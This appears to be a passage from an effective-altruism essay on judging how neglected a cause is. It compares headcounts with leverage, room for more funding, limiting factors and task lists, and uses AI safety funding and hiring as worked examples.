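Comparing part of each field's resources, such as one country's spending in one year, is reliable only if that part is a similar share of each field's total. Suppose two causes each receive $10 million a year in the United States. If that is nearly all of the first cause's funding but a tenth of the second's, the second receives about ten times as much in total.

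Widening the definition of a problem can distort the estimate even more. Suppose a plan to vaccinate 100 people is redefined to include another 100,000 whom nobody can reach because they live in a war zone. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important. Hardly anyone works on reaching the extra people, so the headcount stays the same. Solvability should fall about 1,000-fold, since the next dollar still goes to the original 100. But someone who relies on Kwa's rule that solvability rarely varies by more than a factor of 100 will lower it by a factor of 100 at most, so the plan will look ten times better than before.

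This can happen by accident with a goal such as making good use of resources in space, because success would be enormously valuable but people today may be able to influence only a tiny part of that value. The remedy is to count only the part of the problem that present methods could solve, and to use that same part when estimating all three factors.

Even a consistent estimate is noisy. If each of the three factors typically has a threefold error and the errors are independent, their product typically has a nearly sevenfold error. A twofold advantage in the final estimate then means very little, so it is worth estimating the same quantity by a different method to see whether the two results agree.

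### Looking for gaps in existing projects

Some people would drop neglectedness and keep only importance and tractability, judging tractability at the current margin. They would look at what existing projects do and ask whether a newcomer could improve on them, do good work they have missed, or make the people already working on the problem more productive.

This corrects for counts that include people who achieve little. American politics is crowded, yet effective altruists have started or funded polling and message-testing there that, according to one advocate of this approach, outperformed established organisations. The advocate thinks campaigns leave good methods unused, possibly because the people drawn to politics find it hard to separate strategy from their other beliefs. This approach can also count against a problem that sounds promising. Treating drinking water is important and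 works extremely well, but most tap water in the United States is already safe, so there are few gaps to fill.

Someone has to know the existing projects well enough to judge them. An outsider may see a gap when insiders know the idea was tried and failed years ago. A nearly empty area, though, has few projects to inspect. One researcher, who studied how to make the future go well after AI is aligned, combined tractability and neglectedness into one judgement of "marginal tractability". The researcher found that the best way to make this judgement was to look closely at the most promising interventions, including ones nobody had tried.

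The approach also requires predicting what other people will do. Its advocate at first asked why the number of people working on a problem would matter if you knew you could solve it yourself, but then conceded that it matters whether someone else would solve it. The number of capable people nearby is some evidence of whether someone else would, so the headcount is still useful to people who no longer divide by it.

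### Leverage in place of neglectedness

MacAskill and colleagues suggest a different way to split marginal progress. Let R₀ be the total work needed to solve a problem and X₀ the progress that counts as a full solution. Then

dX/dR = (X₀/R₀) × leverage

The first factor, X₀/R₀, is the average progress per unit of work over the whole problem, and measures tractability. Leverage is the progress from the next unit of work divided by that average. If leverage is 3, the next person-year achieves three times as much as an average one.

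Using leverage avoids the assumption that marginal value always falls as a field grows. Leverage stays at 1 if returns are linear, but falls as the field grows if they are logarithmic. In the logarithmic case, if a full solution takes 10,000 person-years, leverage is about 11 after the first 100 and 1.1 after the first 1,000. A proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum would replace neglectedness with leverage throughout the framework, partly because some work needs a group. For example, a lone settler cannot repopulate an empty country, and people who always joined the smallest of several protests would never form a large one.

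Leverage can describe an S-shaped curve, although one reader doubted it. If 1,000 people are enough for a solution on the invented curve used earlier, where returns were steepest at 500 people, leverage is about 0.18 in a field of 100 and 2.5 in a field of 500, which correctly favours the larger field. But calculating those figures requires knowing the slope of the curve at each point, which is the marginal progress that people wanted to find in the first place. R₀ then cancels, much as R does in the original formula.

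Leverage can also mislead when people quote it on its own. Suppose one problem would take a million person-years to solve. An average person-year solves 0.0001 per cent of it, and the next would solve 0.001 per cent, so its leverage is 10. Another problem would take 1,000 person-years and progresses evenly, so its leverage is 1, but the next person-year would solve 0.1 per cent of it, 100 times the share in the first case. Leverage helps explain why a large field may still have easy work left, but it doesn't make that work easier to find.

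### The best project left unfunded

A funder can sometimes see directly what more money would achieve by asking which good projects still lack it. Charities call this "room for more funding". If the best unfunded project in a field of 1,000 people does 4 units of good per $1,000, and the best in a field of 100 people does 1 unit, the funder should give to the larger field. The funder doesn't have to guess how many opportunities the people already in that field have taken.

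The number of rejected proposals is a poor guide to the quality of the best proposal among them. A famous funder may attract hundreds of weak applications, while a field without a funder may have no rejections because nobody applied. To help outsiders choose, funders would have to publish what they rejected and how good they thought it was, preferably with the estimated value of the last grant they approved.

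AI safety funders have so far published mostly about their own lack of time. Even if the field has 60 grantmakers and they distribute only $200 million a year, each is responsible for more than $3 million on average. Grantmakers report that they often lack the capacity to fund promising opportunities. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving wrote that when the team isn't doing something people wish it would, there is a good chance that nobody has had time to think about it much. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled in size within a year, and Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten.

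These statements suggest that good projects go without money, but they don't show how much good another dollar would do. If a project is unfunded because nobody has read the proposal, giving the foundation another $10 million may change nothing. Another grantmaker could get the project started with money the foundation already has, and so could a donor who can evaluate the project personally and fund it directly.

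A funder can turn down a project for reasons unrelated to its merit. Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic funder of AI safety, rules out whole groups of projects because of constraints on how it positions itself. The best unfunded project in one of those groups may be excellent, but a donor who sees only that the main funder declined it may conclude that it is weak.

Funding conditions can also change quickly while the headcount stays the same. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many AI safety projects, is closing because its managers decided to step back, and EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team. In late April 2026, traders on a prediction market put the chance that Anthropic would go public by the end of March 2027 at 84 per cent. A public offering could bring far more money into the field. An estimate of room for funding made before such a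 change could be badly out of date a year later.

### The limiting factor

A project can be limited by things other than money. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Why we look at the limiting factor instead of the problem scale* (2019) recommends first finding whatever will stop an intervention from growing. In its simplified example, a surgery charity runs out of surgeons long before it runs out of patients, while a vaccination charity can grow much further before it reaches a limit. If ten times as many people needed operations, the surgery charity could not treat any more of them, because it already has more patients than its surgeons can treat.

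Charity Entrepreneurship looked at what had stopped the growth of several charities, including some that GiveWell recommends. None had reached everyone it could help. The Against Malaria Foundation, for instance, was held back by funding and logistics, not by a shortage of people at risk of malaria. Charity Entrepreneurship makes the same point about wild animals. Trillions of them may suffer, but a new charity would run out of staff and donors long before it mattered whether there were a billion animals or a billion billion.

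Identifying a project's limiting factor avoids the assumption that any extra resource helps. One commenter argued that work on anything else is wasted. Doubling the budget of a group that cannot spend its current money may even make things worse by straining its managers. The relevant shortage also depends on what someone can contribute, so a donor should look for projects short of money, and a job-seeker for projects short of staff with the right skills.

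These limits can change, however. Someone who works on wild animal welfare replied that the talent pool for farmed animal work was also very small in the 1970s and 1980s, and grew because people worked on it. On this view, the estimate should include the cost of raising a limit. Suppose a group can help 1,000 animals for $1 each, and must then spend an extra 50 cents per animal to train more staff. The price rises to $1.50 per animal, which may still be lower than in any other field. Charity Entrepreneurship accepted that limits can change but thought that, other things being equal, an intervention is easier if nobody has to build a workforce first. It also warned against arguing from fields that did grow, since others may have attracted similar efforts and failed to grow.

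Unfilled jobs and rejected applicants are the obvious data for judging whether a field is short of people. In AI safety, the two seem to conflict. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, which looks like a surplus of talent, but many also take fewer people than they have room for. At least a few of the 15 to 20 governance fellowships left places unfilled despite receiving plenty of applications, perhaps because too few applicants met their basic requirements.

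Similarly, many openings for generalists reportedly attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. In mid-April 2026, at least three posts on the Effective Altruism Forum discussed how hard it is to hire operations staff and people who build the field through training and recruitment. A commonly reported problem is that candidates tend to be either juniors who share the organisation's aims or experienced managers who don't. So neither a large number of applicants nor a vacancy shows whether a particular extra applicant would be useful.

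Vacancy data can also miss a shortage. If an organisation cannot find a director, a researcher may take over out of duty, and the advertisement disappears although the shortage remains. Other roles stay vacant because the pay is too low or the employer asks for a combination of skills that hardly anyone has. Rejections are just as ambiguous, because reviewers with thousands of applications have little time for each and probably turn away some people who would have done well.

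A programme's results are not much better as a guide to what one more participant would achieve. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety and that 10 per cent founded an AI safety organisation. Those figures are averages for everyone it admitted. An additional fellow, whom it would otherwise have narrowly rejected, might do worse, or might do equally well if selection near the threshold is mostly luck. A programme could learn more by comparing the later work of applicants just above and just below its admission threshold.

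### A list of tasks and their owners

A reader of one critique of the ITN framework noted that problems need a mixture of skills, so job-seekers should ask whether they can fill a gap instead of how tractable the problem is for people in general. Someone assessing a field could look for such gaps systematically by listing the tasks a solution requires and checking whether each has a capable owner, meaning someone with the skills, time and authority to do it.

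Suppose a field succeeds only if all five of its tasks do. Four have strong teams and a 90 per cent chance of success each. The fifth has a 10 per cent chance because nobody capable is working on it. If the outcomes are independent, the field has a 6.6 per cent chance of success. Raising one of the strong tasks to 100 per cent would increase the field's chance to 7.3 per cent, while raising the weak one to 20 per cent would double the field's chance to 13 per cent. These figures would be the same whether the field had 50 people or 5,000.

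A headcount adds together people who cannot do each other's jobs. A task list corrects this by separating the kinds of work. Information security is a plausible example in AI safety. Nearly half of the positions at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board required security skills, according to a recent analysis, but very few programmes train people for this work. Adding a thousand alignment researchers would make the field look much less neglected by headcount, but would do little to protect a model from theft.

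The list's quality depends on the theory behind it. Researchers who think present methods will scale to advanced AI would list different tasks from researchers who think the field needs a new theory, so the two groups would find different gaps. A task may also have no owner because it is unnecessary. Ownership is easy to exaggerate, since an organisation can list a task on its website without anyone there having time to do it.

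Making such a list also takes experts away from their own work, and the list will soon need revision in a field that changes as fast as AI safety. It is most useful for a project whose components are known. The list could omit the most important task if nobody can yet describe the solution to the research problem.

### Forty people against two hundred

A hypothetical example shows how these corrections can change a comparison based on counts. Areas A and B have the same curve relating effective effort to benefit. A has 40 people working on it and B has 200, so by headcount A looks five times as neglected.

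Adjacent fields add the equivalent of 160 full-time workers to A and 50 to B. In addition, half the working time of B's own staff goes to unrelated projects, so they count at one half. Effective effort is then

A: 40 + 160 = 200

B: (200 × 0.5) + 50 = 150

Area A now has more effort behind it than area B. If marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of effort (η = 0.5), an extra full-time worker in A is worth (150/200)^0.5, or about 0.87, times as much as one in B. With the same η, the raw counts would have given a ratio of 2.2.

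The reversal depends on weights that nobody knows precisely. Suppose A's 160 equivalents come from 800 people in adjacent fields, with a relevance weight of 20 per cent. The table changes only that weight.

| Relevance of A's 800 adjacent workers | Effective effort in A | Marginal value in A relative to B, η = 0.5 | The same, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 1.37 | 1.88 |
| 10% | 120 | 1.12 | 1.25 |
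| 20% | 200 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 360 | 0.65 | 0.42 |

The two areas tie at a relevance of just under 14 per cent. Someone who thinks the true figure is anywhere from 5 to 40 per cent can't say which area is better, but can say that A no longer has a fivefold advantage. At η = 0.5, A is somewhere between about a third better and about a third worse than B across that range, and a difference in personal fit could easily outweigh that.

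The reason for a weight can matter as much as its size. The calculation assumed that a newcomer to B would work on the problem full-time. If employers in B would instead assign the newcomer the same unrelated projects as everyone else, only half of the newcomer's time would count, and joining A would be worth 1.7 times as much as joining B. An analyst who recorded only the final totals of 200 and 150 would miss this difference.

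### Counts as a first screen

The best defence of counting is that it is quick. Suppose a foundation has a list of 1,000 possible causes, and for each one a rough count takes an hour while a good direct estimate takes two weeks. One person would need about 40 years to estimate them all, but could count them all in six months and then estimate the most promising 50 in another two years.

A screen like this doesn't need accurate counts if the causes differ enough. Estimates of the total for AI safety differ fourfold, while resources across causes can differ by a factor of 10,000 or more. Even if η is only 0.375, that larger difference implies about a 30-fold difference in marginal value between otherwise similar problems. The screen gives no information if returns are linear, though, and it ranks causes in the wrong order if returns are increasing. Feng expects diminishing returns where benefits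 are modular, additive and independent, as when a charity hands out bed nets or persuades one more company to stop using cages. Counts are more trustworthy there than in fields where one project makes the next more effective.

*Should you still use the ITN framework?* criticises the framework but recommends it for a one-minute judgement about something in the news. It also describes a use for importance and neglectedness without tractability when a cause is so new that nobody has an intervention in mind. A direct estimate would then have enormous error margins, but a very important and highly neglected area may justify a serious search for interventions.

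Researchers at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, first rank problems by the ratio of importance to the resources already committed. They then judge whether other factors that affect progress, such as political opposition, financial incentives and the number of parties that have to cooperate, could overturn the ranking. Nuclear power, for example, is much more neglected than renewable energy but arguably less popular at any level of spending. The ranking is coarse, and the method often won't clearly identify which problem should come first.

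The danger of screening out crowded areas is that nobody looks at them again. People in effective altruism sometimes treat "that's not neglected" as enough reason to reject a project. A foundation can reduce this risk by examining a few crowded areas each year, especially those where insiders report obvious gaps. If these are as good as the areas that passed, the screen is too strict.

A better indicator is worth its cost when it could change a large decision. Suppose a donor's preferred area does 1 unit of good per dollar, and a $100,000 study has a 30 per cent chance of finding another area that does 1.5. If the donor buys the study and follows its findings, each remaining dollar does 1.15 units on average. A donor with $10 million gains nearly 1.4 million units, after accounting for the cost of the study. The study is worth buying for anyone with more than about $770,000 to give. Someone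 with less should rely on the count, unless a larger donor has already paid for the study and published it.
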